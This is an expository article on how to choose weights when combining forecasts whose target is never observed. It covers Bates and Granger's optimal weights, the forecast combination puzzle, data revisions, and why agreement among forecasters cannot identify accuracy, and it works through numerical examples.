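# Optimal weights for combining forecasts when the target is never observed

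## What combination weights are and what an observed target contributes

A combined forecast merges several forecasts into one, usually by taking their weighted average. In 1906 the English scientist Francis Galton visited a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and he observed that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's actual weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea back at least to that contest and credit a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger with popularising it. Bates and Granger asked which weights would make the error of the average as small as possible, and called those weights optimal.

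That notion of optimality relies on outcomes, such as the ox's weight on a scale. Some quantities are never observed: the true growth of an economy, the volatility of a share price on a given day, the climate's underlying response to emissions, the probability of human extinction. People still forecast these quantities, and others average the forecasts, so they have to choose weights. It is not obvious which ways of choosing weights are still meaningful when the result can't be checked against an outcome.

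### The basic terms

The *target* is the quantity being forecast, whether or not anyone ever observes it. In their course notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan use the example of the interest rate that the US Federal Reserve was due to announce on 1 February 2023. Their sources included a Citigroup economist who expected a rise of a quarter of a percentage point, and market prices that implied a 94.3% probability of such a rise. *Combination weights* are the numbers one multiplies the individual forecasts by before adding them into one combined forecast.

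A forecast's *error* is the forecast minus the target. A forecast is *unbiased* if its errors average zero over many occasions. If every forecast is unbiased and the weights sum to one, the combined forecast is unbiased too, because its error is then the weighted sum of the individual errors.

A *loss* is a rule for how bad an error is. Squared error is the usual loss and the default from here on. It counts an error of 2 four times as much as an error of 1. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) explains that the best weights under squared error depend only on averages, variances and covariances, not on the full shape of the distributions.

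The *error variance* of an unbiased forecast is its average squared error. The *error covariance* of two unbiased forecasts is the average product of their errors. It is positive when the forecasts tend to err in the same direction, negative when they tend to err in opposite directions, and zero when they do neither. The *common error* of several forecasts is the part of the error they share, which averaging cannot remove. A forecast's *individual error* is the part it shares with no other forecast.

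*Population-optimal* weights minimise expected loss under the true joint distribution of target and forecasts. *Estimated weights*, computed from a finite record, differ from them by sampling error, which shrinks as the record grows. A missing target causes a different problem. A parameter is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Without outcomes, even unlimited forecasts may not determine the population-optimal weights.

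### The general formula

Suppose that the target and all the forecasts have mean zero, which one can arrange by subtracting from each its own average. (For the target this already takes some outside knowledge.) Write Y for the target, f₁, f₂ and so on for the forecasts, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. The expected squared error of the combined forecast is

Var(Y) − 2 Σᵢ wᵢ Cov(fᵢ, Y) + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ).

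This is a quadratic expression in the weights, so the minimum lies where its slope with respect to every weight is zero. That condition gives one linear equation for each forecast:

Σⱼ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) wⱼ = Cov(fᵢ, Y).

Now collect the covariances among the forecasts in a square table C, the covariance matrix, and the covariances of the forecasts with the target in a column ρ. Solving the simultaneous equations gives

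w = C⁻¹ρ.

Here C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying by C⁻¹ undoes multiplication by C, just as division undoes multiplication by an ordinary number. The solution is standard, and *Forecast Combinations* (Timmermann, 2006) characterises it for targets and forecasts that are jointly normal.

Dror, Nadler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unsupervised Ensemble Regression* that only one of the two factors can be estimated directly when outcomes are missing. The matrix C involves only forecasts, so a long enough list of them is sufficient to estimate it. Each entry of ρ is the average product of a forecast and the target, so estimating it directly requires cases in which the target is known. The target's variance affects the expected error but not the weights. So, apart from the target's average, ρ is all that an observed target contributes to the choice of weights.

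Bates and Granger's version looks different because it works with forecast errors. It assumes unbiased forecasts, forces the weights to sum to one, and computes them from the covariance matrix of the errors. Every entry in that matrix involves the target. Forcing the weights to sum to one loses a little accuracy if the target's average is known. Fixler and Nalewaik (2009), in *News, Noise, and Estimates of the “True” Unobserved State of the Economy*, suggest the restriction when one has little confidence in that average.

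### Two forecasts, with outcomes and without

Take two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors, and let the error variances be 1 and 3. Put weight w on the more accurate forecast and 1 − w on the other. The combined error variance is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 3,

and its slope is zero when 2w = 6(1 − w), that is, at w = 0.75. The best weights are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined error variance is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. That beats either forecast alone. A plain average would have an error variance of 1, no better than the more accurate forecast by itself.

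These weights are inversely proportional to the error variances, and Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive the same rule for any number of unbiased forecasts with independent errors. They add that most errors are not independent in practice. If the errors have covariance c, and v₁ and v₂ are the two error variances, the best weight on forecast 1 becomes

(v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

If the two forecasts' errors are correlated strongly enough, one weight becomes negative. With error variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 1.5, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The less accurate forecast tends to err in the same direction as the other but by more, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the error.

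Without observed outcomes, we can still calculate the difference between the two forecasts, because the target cancels out of it. The variance of that difference is v₁ + v₂ − 2c, the denominator of the weight. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) builds on this relation to assess predictors without knowing the right answers. In the example, the variance of the difference is 4, which fits error variances of 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1 equally well. The best weight on forecast 1 is then 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and we can't tell which because the numerator is unknown. If the error variances are really 1 and 3, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give a combined error variance of 1.75, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using forecast 1 alone.

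Adding forecasts does not by itself provide enough equations. With n forecasts, the pairwise differences give n(n − 1)/2 equations for n(n + 1)/2 unknown error variances and covariances, which is always n too few. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that three forecasts are enough if their errors are independent, because the three equations then have only the three error variances as unknowns.

A long record of two forecasts also gives the variance of each and their covariance, not just the variance of their difference. Suppose the variances are 6 and 8 and the covariance is 5, so that the variance of the difference is again 6 + 8 − 10 = 4. If the errors are unrelated to the target and to each other, the covariance of 5 must come from movements in the target. Subtracting it leaves error variances of 6 − 5 = 1 and 8 − 5 = 3, so two forecasts are enough to find them. *Investigating the agreement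 between methods of different precision* (2022) uses this decomposition for pairs of measurement methods. The idea of using a second instrument to judge the precision of the first is much older. Lombard and Potgieter, in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators*, credit it to a 1948 proposal by Grubbs.

Everything there depends on the errors being unrelated to the target. Without that assumption, the same forecasts are compatible with all three rows below. In each row the forecasts have variances of 6 and 8 and a covariance of 5, and their errors are uncorrelated with each other.

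| Variance of the target | Covariance of the target with forecast 1 | Covariance of the target with forecast 2 | Error variances | Best weights that sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 and 3 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 3 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

(Without the sum-to-one rule, the general formula gives about 0.65 and 0.22 when the target's variance is 5. The ratio is still three to one, but both forecasts shrink towards the known average of zero, and the error variance falls from 0.75 to about 0.65.)

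If the target variance is 9, each forecast's covariance with the target equals the forecast's own variance. This happens whenever forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that across the occasions when a forecaster names a given number, the target averages that number. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, assume calibration because it lets them calculate ρ from the forecasts alone and so combine forecasts without any outcomes. In their account, a forecast varies more because the forecaster has used more information, whereas in the measurement-error account it varies more because it is noisier. The more variable forecast therefore gets the larger weight in the first account and the smaller in the second, and the forecasts in the table cannot show which is right. Fixler and Nalewaik faced the same ambiguity with two official estimates of US output growth. Known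 outcomes would resolve it by supplying the covariances with the target.

### Recovering the target and matching the forecasts

So far, "good" weights have been those that bring the combined forecast close to the target. This is the *recovery criterion*. Under another standard, the *matching criterion*, weights are good if the combined forecast is close to the forecasts that people or models issued. Matching is a sensible aim for someone who wants to report what a panel believes. Satopää and colleagues make a related distinction between opinion polls, which typically ask voters whom they will vote for, and prediction polls, which could ask the same voters who will win their state. A liberal in a conservative state is likely to answer the two questions differently.

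The two criteria can disagree even in the small example. Measure matching by the average squared distance between the combined forecast and each of the two originals. With weight w on forecast 1, that average is

4 × (w² + (1 − w)²) / 2,

which is smallest at w = 0.5, whichever row of the table is true. If the error variances are in fact 1 and 3, moving from equal weights to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.75. It also raises the average squared distance from the forecasts, from 1 to 1.25. The move helps by one criterion and hurts by the other.

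An error shared by both forecasts makes a combination less accurate without changing how closely it matches them. Suppose both forecasters rely on the same faulty survey, which adds an identical error of variance 10 to both forecasts, unrelated to their individual errors. The difference between the forecasts still has a variance of 4, and every choice of weights matches the forecasts exactly as well as before. But the error variance at weights of 0.75 and 0.25 rises from 0.75 to 10.75.

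*Stable but Hidden* (2026), a paper on models that must predict for combinations of inputs missing from their data, separates three quantities for a similar reason: a model's actual error, how much all the admissible possibilities compatible with the data differ, and how much the fitted models differ. An ensemble lets one measure only the spread of the fitted models, and the paper studies when this fails to reveal the spread of the possibilities.

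### Four situations

How much one can learn about ρ depends on what becomes of the target.

The target may be published, as the Federal Reserve's decision was when the bank announced it. After enough announcements, one can compare past forecasts with past outcomes and estimate ρ directly, and the remaining difficulty is sampling error.

Sometimes the target is unobserved but a noisy *proxy* is available, which is an observed variable equal to the target plus noise. For example, nobody observes the volatility of a share price on a given day, but the day's price movements give a rough indication of it. If the noise is uncorrelated with the forecasts, each forecast has the same covariance with the proxy as with the target, so ρ can be obtained from the proxy. This doesn't work if the same disturbance affects both the proxy and the forecasts.

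In other cases the target is observed, but too late. Satopää and colleagues describe a forecasting project that asked whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade any of eight major French banks between 30 July and 31 December 2012. The project collected 1,669 predictions from 522 forecasters before the answer turned out to be no. Anyone who wanted to weight those forecasters in August had no outcome for that question. One can sometimes use a *seed question* instead, which is a question with a known or soon-known answer, to score experts before trusting them elsewhere. This replaces the missing covariances with covariances from other cases, and it assumes that skill carries over. For climate projections that reach to the end of the century, most of the people who need the answer will not live to see it.

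Some targets are never observed. Statistical agencies publish and revise estimates of US output growth, but no revision is the true figure. Fixler and Nalewaik point out that the true growth rate still has a quite precise definition, so an unobserved target need not be vague. But however long the record of past forecasts is, there are no outcomes to compare them with, so ρ cannot be computed.

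## US economic surveys: optimal weights when the outcome is published

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks professional forecasters four times a year about US output, inflation, unemployment and other economic variables over the coming quarters. Records of this Survey of Professional Forecasters begin in 1968. Statistical agencies later publish figures for the same variables, so anyone can compute the error of an old forecast. The standard theory of combination weights fits this situation well.

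Two forecasters of output growth are enough to show how it works. The numbers are invented and in per cent.

| Quarter | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Published growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

A's errors are 1.2, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, and B's are 0.2, 1.6, −1.4 and −0.4. Both sets average zero. The error variances are 0.98 and 1.18 and the error covariance is 0.58, so the two-forecast formula gives A a weight of (1.18 − 0.58) / (0.98 + 1.18 − 1.16) = 0.6. The combined error variance is 0.82 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.83 with equal weights.

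### Bates and Granger's weights for any number of forecasts

Put the error variances and covariances of n forecasts in a square table V, with the variances on the diagonal. The combined error variance is Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Vᵢⱼ, and Bates and Granger's rule requires the weights to sum to one. Now move a little weight from one forecast to another, which keeps the sum at one. If the weights were already the best ones, a small move in either direction cannot lower the error variance. That is possible only if

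Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ wⱼ = λ

with the same number λ for every forecast i. The left side is the covariance between forecast i's error and the error of the combination. If it were lower for one forecast than for another, shifting weight towards the first would help. Solving these equations gives

w = V⁻¹1 / (1ᵀV⁻¹1),

where 1 is a column of ones and 1ᵀ is the same column written as a row. In words, forecast i's weight is the sum of row i of the inverse table, divided by the sum of all the entries in that table. The number λ turns out to be the smallest attainable error variance. In the example, both A's and B's errors have a covariance of 0.82 with the combined error.

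A shock that nobody foresaw, such as a jump in the oil price, adds the same amount to every entry of V. It therefore raises all these covariances equally and leaves the weights unchanged, although it makes the combined forecast worse.

### The same weights from a regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan connected these weights to linear regression, which fits one variable as a weighted sum of others by choosing the coefficients that minimize the average squared gap between the outcome and the fitted value. If the outcome is published growth and the explanatory variables are the forecasts, the coefficients are the combination weights. The World Bank's technical guide *Forecast Combination* gives the formula for the weights as the inverse of the matrix of summed products of the forecasts, multiplied by the summed products of forecasts and outcomes. This is the general solution C⁻¹ρ, computed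 from a finite record.

To force the weights to sum to one, subtract forecast 2 from everything and regress Y − f₂ on f₁ − f₂. For unbiased forecasts the coefficient is

Cov(Y − f₂, f₁ − f₂) / Var(f₁ − f₂).

Y − f₂ is minus the error of forecast 2, and f₁ − f₂ is the difference between the two errors, so the numerator equals v₂ − c and the denominator equals v₁ + v₂ − 2c. Their ratio is again Bates and Granger's weight. In the table, f₁ − f₂ alternates between 1 and −1, and Y − f₂ takes the values −0.2, −1.6, 1.4 and 0.4. The products are −0.2, 1.6, 1.4 and −0.4, which average 0.6.

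Granger and Ramanathan also considered a version with a constant term, which corrects forecasts that run too high or too low on average. Every version regresses the outcome on the forecasts, so none can be estimated without the outcomes in the last column of the table.

### When equal weights are the best weights

How much a combination can improve on its components depends, according to Timmermann's 2006 chapter, on factors such as the correlation between forecast errors and the relative size of the error variances. The effect of correlation is easiest to see when n forecasts all have error variance v and every pair of errors has correlation r. The error variance of their plain average is then

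v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With v = 1 and r = 0.8, combining ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 0.82, and combining forty reduces it to 0.805. Adding more forecasts cannot reduce it below 0.8, the variance of the common error.

Equal weights are population-optimal in this symmetric case and in many less symmetric ones. With equal weights, the covariance between forecast i's error and the combined error is the sum of row i of V divided by n, so equal weights are optimal whenever all the rows of V have the same sum. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give examples with four forecasters and unequal correlations. Suppose the four sit around a table, and each one's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each neighbour's and 0.4 with those of the person opposite. Every row of V then sums to 2.6, so the plain average is the best combination.

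Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, suggest that real forecasts may come close to this condition. Many methods produce similar error variances and covariances, perhaps because much of the error comes from events that none of them predicted. They add that people usually drop clearly poor models before averaging. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in a paper also titled *Forecast Combinations*, warn that equal weights will not keep performing well in a pool dominated by poor forecasts. When the target is never observed, it is much harder to know which forecasts to drop.

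### How the survey average performs

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann compared the survey with four statistical models for 14 US variables, including output, unemployment and two measures of inflation, at horizons of one to four quarters. One model predicted each variable from its own past, another added factors summarising a large set of economic series, and the other two were non-linear. They re-estimated the models as data accumulated and evaluated the forecasts over the years 1989 to 2006.

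The plain average of the survey forecasts was more accurate than all four models in 36 of the 56 combinations of variable and horizon. With data starting in 1986 instead of 1981, the number fell to 25, less than half. These counts also overstate the evidence, since many of the variables move together and a four-quarter forecast covers some of the same months as a three-quarter one.

Equal weights also generally did better than weights that favored forecasters with better records. When the survey average was combined with the four models, equal weights on all five were more accurate than estimated weights in 38 of 56 cases, though the estimated weights did better for unemployment. A statistical criterion was used to choose one of 65,536 possible regressions for each variable, horizon and quarter, so the poorer results for estimated weights reflect error from choosing a specification as well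 as from estimating the weights. The equally weighted combination was more accurate than the survey average alone in only 18 cases.

Equal weights often outperform estimated optimal weights, a pattern economists call the *forecast combination puzzle*. It was familiar long before 2010. Clemen's annotated review of the literature, *Combining forecasts* (1989), found that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Elliott and Liao note that the pattern already appeared in Bates and Granger's paper, and that Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, appears to use simple averages.

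### Why estimated weights often do worse

The usual explanation is estimation error. Elliott and Liao associate this explanation with Smith and Wallis (2009) and Claeskens and colleagues (2016). Population-optimal weights cannot do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are among the options they were chosen from. But population-optimal weights have to be estimated, and the errors can be large enough to eliminate their advantage.

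With two forecasts, write w* for the best weight, ŵ for its estimate and D for the variance of the difference between the forecasts. At any weight w, the combined error variance exceeds its minimum by

(w − w*)² × D.

Equal weights therefore add a fixed (0.5 − w*)² × D to the average squared error. Estimated weights add the variance of ŵ times D, if the estimates scatter around w* independently of the next forecasts. Citing Claeskens and colleagues, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) use this variance term in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* to explain why estimated weights so often do worse than equal weights. Estimating the weight reduces the average squared error only if the typical error in the estimate is smaller than the distance between w* and one half.

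In the example w* is 0.6 and D is 1, so equal weights add 0.01 to the mean squared error. Suppose the four quarters in the table give the true variances and covariance, and that errors are independent across quarters. The variance of a weight estimated from T quarters is then about 0.82/T, which falls to 0.01 only when T reaches 82. An analyst would therefore need more than twenty years of quarterly data before estimated weights outperformed equal weights. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann had 68 forecasts to evaluate for most variables at each horizon.

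More forecasts mean more weights to estimate. Elliott and Liao find that, under conditions favourable to regression, estimating weights for m forecasts from T observations adds roughly (m − 1)/T times the smallest attainable loss, or about 13% for ten forecasts and 68 quarters. This increase does not appear in the data used for estimation, where additional weights can only improve the fit. Elliott and Timmermann show in their review that each additional coefficient in an ordinary regression lowers the expected squared error on the estimation data by a fraction 1/T and raises it on new data by about the same fraction.

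This explanation holds only if the attainable gain is small, which Elliott and Liao examined. They took every group of three forecasters in the survey who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 groups in all. The estimated weights necessarily did at least as well as the plain average on the data used to estimate them, but the plain average did better on other data in about half the groups.

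They also asked how large the gain from optimal weights could be if forecasters have equal error variances, no two of them have negatively correlated errors, and no optimal weight is negative. In the worst case for the plain average, some forecasters have uncorrelated errors and the others cannot improve their combined forecast. For example, suppose three forecasters each have an error variance of 1. The first two have uncorrelated errors, and the third's errors have correlation 0.5 with those of each. The best combination gives the third forecaster zero weight and averages the other two, for a variance of 0.5. Averaging all three gives 0.556. If an unforeseeable shock of variance 1 also hits everyone, the variances become 1.5 and 1.556, so the gain is less than 4%. By the (m − 1)/T rule, estimating the two free weights adds more error variance than optimal weights remove until the record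 exceeds 54 quarters.

Elliott and Liao based those restrictions on the survey itself, where pairs of forecasters had similar error variances and positively correlated errors. To separate out the surprise that affected every forecaster, they needed the best forecast available at the time. Nobody observes that forecast, so they substituted a simple model that predicts growth from its previous value. If forecasters all knew something that this model missed, their shared knowledge would look like shared error, so some of the measured correlation may come from the substitution.

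### Compromises between equal and estimated weights

A natural response is *shrinkage*, which moves an estimated weight part of the way back towards equality. Suppose one uses 0.5 + s × (ŵ − 0.5), with s between 0 and 1. Setting the slope of the expected cost to zero gives the best s as

(w* − 0.5)² / ((w* − 0.5)² + Var(ŵ)).

In the example, an analyst with 20 quarters of data should move only about a fifth of the way from equal weights to the estimate, and one with 82 quarters should move halfway. The formula for s contains w*, which the analyst doesn't know, so in practice the analyst has to estimate s or choose it by judgement. The World Bank guide describes a related method with a single adjustable number. At 0 every model gets equal weight, and at 1 the weights are inversely proportional to past mean squared errors.

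Another compromise is to forbid negative weights. When forecasts are strongly correlated, the best weight can be negative, as in the example with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, but estimates of such weights are very imprecise. According to work by Radchenko and colleagues (2023), cited by Kim and colleagues, keeping the weights between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but greatly reduces the variance.

Forecasters also join and leave survey panels, so few have answered in all the same quarters. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, point out that this makes ordinary regression infeasible. They propose either correcting the plain average for bias or filling the gaps in the panel with estimates. Since the missing data are forecasts and the outcomes are published, researchers can still test whether a remedy improves accuracy.

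### Changing conditions and weak tests

A longer record reduces sampling error. But if the best weights change over time, regression estimates their average over the record, which may not suit any particular quarter. Using only recent data reduces this problem but increases sampling error.

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann studied a simple case of this kind. The target follows one economic factor in some periods and a different factor in others, and each of two forecasts tracks only one factor. Let R₁ and R₂ be the variance of the target that each forecast explains on its own. If the factors are unrelated, forecast 1 alone has an error variance of Var(Y) − R₁, while the plain average has an error variance of Var(Y) − ¾(R₁ + R₂). The average beats both forecasts as long as neither explains more than three times as much as the other. When the two factors are equally variable and the forecasts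 equally noisy, this holds if the target follows the first factor between about 37% and 63% of the time.

That result explains why an average can beat the best single forecast, but it doesn't compare equal weights with estimated ones. In this model the population-optimal weights would be 1 and 1, since each forecast covers something the other misses. The paper also simulates models fitted to US data. Models without such changes could not reproduce the observed performance of combinations, and models with them came only modestly closer, so instability seems to be at most part of the explanation.

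*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual tests of forecast accuracy use the wrong reference distribution when researchers compare combinations, and often fail to detect a real advantage of optimised weights. More efficient estimation, where feasible, would avoid the problem. This argument is compatible with Elliott and Liao's account, since a gain of 1% would be hard to detect with any test. A tie in a short record is therefore poor evidence that two sets of weights are equally good.

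All of these explanations concern how accurately the weights can be estimated from a record of outcomes. In stable conditions, a long enough record would resolve the puzzle. A missing target is a different problem, and more forecasts alone won't necessarily solve it. Equal weights do well in economic surveys because the forecasters are similarly accurate, which we know from published outcomes. Their success there doesn't show that they are right when the target is unobserved.

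### Optimal for which loss?

Everything so far assumes squared error. Chan and Pauwels (2023) show that, under mild assumptions about the errors and if the weights sum to one, minimising the average absolute error gives the same weights as minimising the average squared error.

Both of those losses penalize overprediction and underprediction of the same size equally, but users often consider one worse than the other. Elliott and Timmermann's review describes evidence that the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts of growth tend to be cautious, as one would expect if the Fed considers overprediction worse. If the forecast is too optimistic when the economy is weak, the Fed may do too little to support the economy.

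*Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* (Elliott and Timmermann, 2004) shows that the best weights can change substantially when the loss is asymmetric and the errors are skewed, meaning that large errors occur mostly on one side. Suppose forecast A is 3 points too high one time in ten and a third of a point too low otherwise, while forecast B is 3 points too low one time in ten and a third of a point too high otherwise. Both are unbiased with an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, equal weights minimize the expected squared error.

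If squared errors count four times when the forecast is too high, the expected loss becomes 3.7 for A alone and 1.3 for B alone, because A's large errors are in that direction. Across the four possible pairs of errors, the best weight on A is 0.26, which gives an expected loss of 0.96, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. Two people with the same forecasts and outcomes can therefore need different weights because different errors harm them.

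Elliott and Timmermann found that this kind of asymmetry can reverse the usual ranking, in which equal weights beat estimated ones. Van Eijk likewise argues in *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting* that the usual justification for equal weights does not extend to asymmetric loss. But the weights still have to be estimated, and when the loss depends mainly on rare large errors, few observations are informative.

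### Which release counts as the outcome

Even for US output, "the outcome" is ambiguous, because agencies revise their first figure as better data arrive or their methods change. In their review, Elliott and Timmermann warn forecasters to be careful about which *vintage* of a variable they are predicting, meaning the version of the data available on a particular date. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann used the first release.

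The choice can change the weights. In the table at the start, suppose the agency later revises growth in quarter 2 from 1.4% to 2.2%. That is closer to forecaster B's prediction of 3.0%, so the weight on A falls from 0.6 to 0.4. On the revised figures, the mean squared error is 0.58 with the original weights, 0.55 with equal weights and 0.54 with the new ones.

In general, revisions change the weight on forecast 1 by the average product of the revision and f₁ − f₂, divided by the average square of f₁ − f₂. This change averages out to zero over a long record if the revisions are unrelated to the disagreement between the forecasters, but not if they tend to move the outcome towards one forecaster's forecasts.

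Kim and colleagues measured the effect of having a combining method learn from one version of the outcome and judging it on another. They used one-day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European market zones, where operators publish a provisional figure quickly and a settled one months later. The method combined each operator's forecast with two corrected versions of it, one using a correction fixed in advance and the other a correction that kept learning from recent errors. The weights shifted towards the forecasts that had been more accurate. Judged on the settled figures, the method improved on the operator's forecast in four of the seven zones when it learned from provisional figures, and in all seven when it learned from settled ones. It still did so in all seven in a test where the settled figures arrived thirty days late.

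They attribute the failures to a bias the forecasts shared after learning from the provisional figures. If every forecast is too high by the same amount, any weighted average with weights summing to one is too high by that amount too. Economic surveys differ because their forecasters do not automatically adjust to the release an analyst chooses. The test is therefore better evidence that a mismatch between releases can do harm than of how much it harms GDP forecasts.

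Nobody can score a four-quarter forecast until a year has passed, and revisions to the published figure may take much longer, so the weights always rely on older forecasts. Kim and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Hassoun and colleagues for outcomes that become known only at the end of a period. Until then, the method adjusts its weights when forecasts change abruptly, but one cannot tell from a jump alone whether a forecast has become more accurate.

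The framework in Elliott and Timmermann's review treats the outcome as data even when it is revised, because every past outcome is a known number once the forecaster has chosen a vintage. The forecaster looks for the method with the smallest expected loss, estimating that loss by averaging over past pairs of forecast and outcome. The review also discusses unobserved quantities, such as the current state of the business cycle, which economists infer from several published series. It presents these estimates as useful because they may help predict later developments.

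That works for predicting the first release, or the figure after three years of revisions. The weights that minimise expected loss against true growth are also well defined, even though true growth is never observed. But the average loss over past outcomes measures how far the combined forecast was from a published estimate. How far the resulting weights are from the best ones for true growth depends on how the errors in that estimate relate to the forecasts.

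## A panel of forecasts with no outcomes: what agreement can and cannot show

When a seismic network detects an earthquake, each station estimates the magnitude from its own signal and its distance from the source, and the network merges the estimates. *Crowdsourcing Regression* (Tenzer, Dror and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one example of a common situation, in which people have a table of many estimates of many quantities but no column of correct answers.

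A table of forecasts without outcomes still shows how much each forecaster's numbers vary and whose numbers move together. That is enough to choose weights by the matching criterion. Choosing them by the recovery criterion also requires an assumption about the forecasters' errors, and the table often can't show whether that assumption is true.

### Matching has a definite answer

Equal weights matched two forecasts best, and the same holds for any number of them. If one number c has to stand in for n forecasts whose mean is f̄, the total squared distance is

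Σᵢ (fᵢ − c)² = Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)² + n(c − f̄)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c is the mean. The plain average is therefore the best match on every occasion, whatever the target is.

Another kind of matching uses many occasions together to find the single series that best explains the forecasters' ups and downs. This series is the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the forecasts with the largest variance when the squares of the weights must add up to one. Its weights form the *leading eigenvector* of the covariance matrix C, which is the column v that C stretches by the largest factor without changing its direction. That factor, the *eigenvalue*, equals the variance of the component.

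The average gives every forecaster equal weight, while the principal component gives more weight to those whose forecasts vary a lot and move with many others. But neither calculation uses ρ, the covariances of the forecasts with the target.

### Two worlds with the same forecasts

Imagine three analysts who estimate the underlying growth of an economy. Analysts 1 and 2 both follow tax receipts, a, and each misreads them slightly. Analyst 3 follows electricity use, b, and reads it perfectly:

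f₁ = a + u₁, f₂ = a + u₂, f₃ = b.

Let a and b be independent, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be independent of everything else, each with variance 0.5. The forecasts then have variances of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The covariance of f₁ and f₂ is 1, and f₃ is uncorrelated with both.

If growth is really a, ρ is (1, 1, 0). By symmetry, analysts 1 and 2 get the same weight w, and the general formula gives 1.5w + w = 1, so the best weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0). If growth is really b, ρ is (0, 0, 1) and the best weights are (0, 0, 1). The error variances are as follows.

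| Weights | If the target is a | If the target is b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 (always forecast the known mean) | 1 | 1 |

The target does not appear in the three equations for the forecasts, so the forecasts have exactly the same distribution in both worlds. No number of additional forecasts would show which world we are in, but a single outcome would be enough, because analyst 3 is exactly right in one world and almost certainly wrong in the other.

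The first principal component has weights of about (0.71, 0.71, 0) and a variance of 2.5, out of a total of 4 for the three forecasts. It gives weight only to analysts 1 and 2 in both worlds. With the right scale, the weights become (0.4, 0.4, 0), which is the best combination if the target is a. If the target is b, this combination is worse than ignoring all three analysts. A score that rewards agreement with other forecasters, as some methods for probability questions do, would favour the same pair.

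Analysts 1 and 2 agree because they both follow a. They are both roughly right if a is the target and share an error if it isn't, but their forecasts have a correlation of two thirds either way.

The component's weights are easy to change. If analyst 3 doubled every forecast, the variance of those forecasts would rise to 4 and the component would put all its weight on analyst 3, although nobody had learned anything. Rescaling all forecasts to the same variance would prevent this, but even then, adding two analysts who copied analyst 3 would have the same effect.

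Someone with outside knowledge can do better. If p is the probability that the target is a, the weights with the smallest expected loss are (0.4p, 0.4p, 1 − p). At p = 0.5 these are (0.2, 0.2, 0.5), with an expected error variance of 0.55. The weights still satisfy the recovery criterion, given that belief. But p has to come from knowing how tax receipts and electricity use relate to growth, because the forecasts are equally probable in both worlds and so cannot change it.

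### Treating the best possible forecast as a hidden factor

One way to restore recovery is to assume that forecasters have nothing in common except the truth. Chan, Stock and Watson (1999), in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*, build their method around a version of this assumption. Let μ be the best forecast that anyone could make with the information available at the time, known as the *conditional expectation* of the outcome. The outcome equals μ plus a surprise that nobody could foresee. Each forecast is

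fᵢ = λᵢμ + eᵢ.

The *loading* λᵢ measures how strongly forecast i responds to μ, and the remainder eᵢ is uncorrelated with μ. A forecaster who reacts too little to news has a loading below one. One can split any forecast this way, so the equation alone assumes very little.

Write σ² for the variance of μ, Λ for the column of loadings and Σ for the covariance matrix of the remainders. The best weights are

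w = (Σ + σ²ΛΛᵀ)⁻¹ σ²Λ.

This is C⁻¹ρ again, since the matrix in brackets is C and σ²Λ is ρ. If all m forecasts have a loading of one and uncorrelated remainders with variance s, each weight is σ²/(s + mσ²). For analysts 1 and 2, with σ² = 1 and s = 0.5, each weight is 0.4.

Chan and colleagues turn this into a factor model by also assuming that the remainders are uncorrelated with each other. In the example, this rules out b as the target. If μ were b, analysts 1 and 2 would have loadings of zero and remainders of a + u₁ and a + u₂, which have a covariance of 1. They concede that there is no reason for a panel of forecasts to satisfy the assumption exactly. With many forecasts, a weaker version that allows some correlation among the remainders is enough. A large bloc of forecasters with the same mistaken idea would violate the weaker version too.

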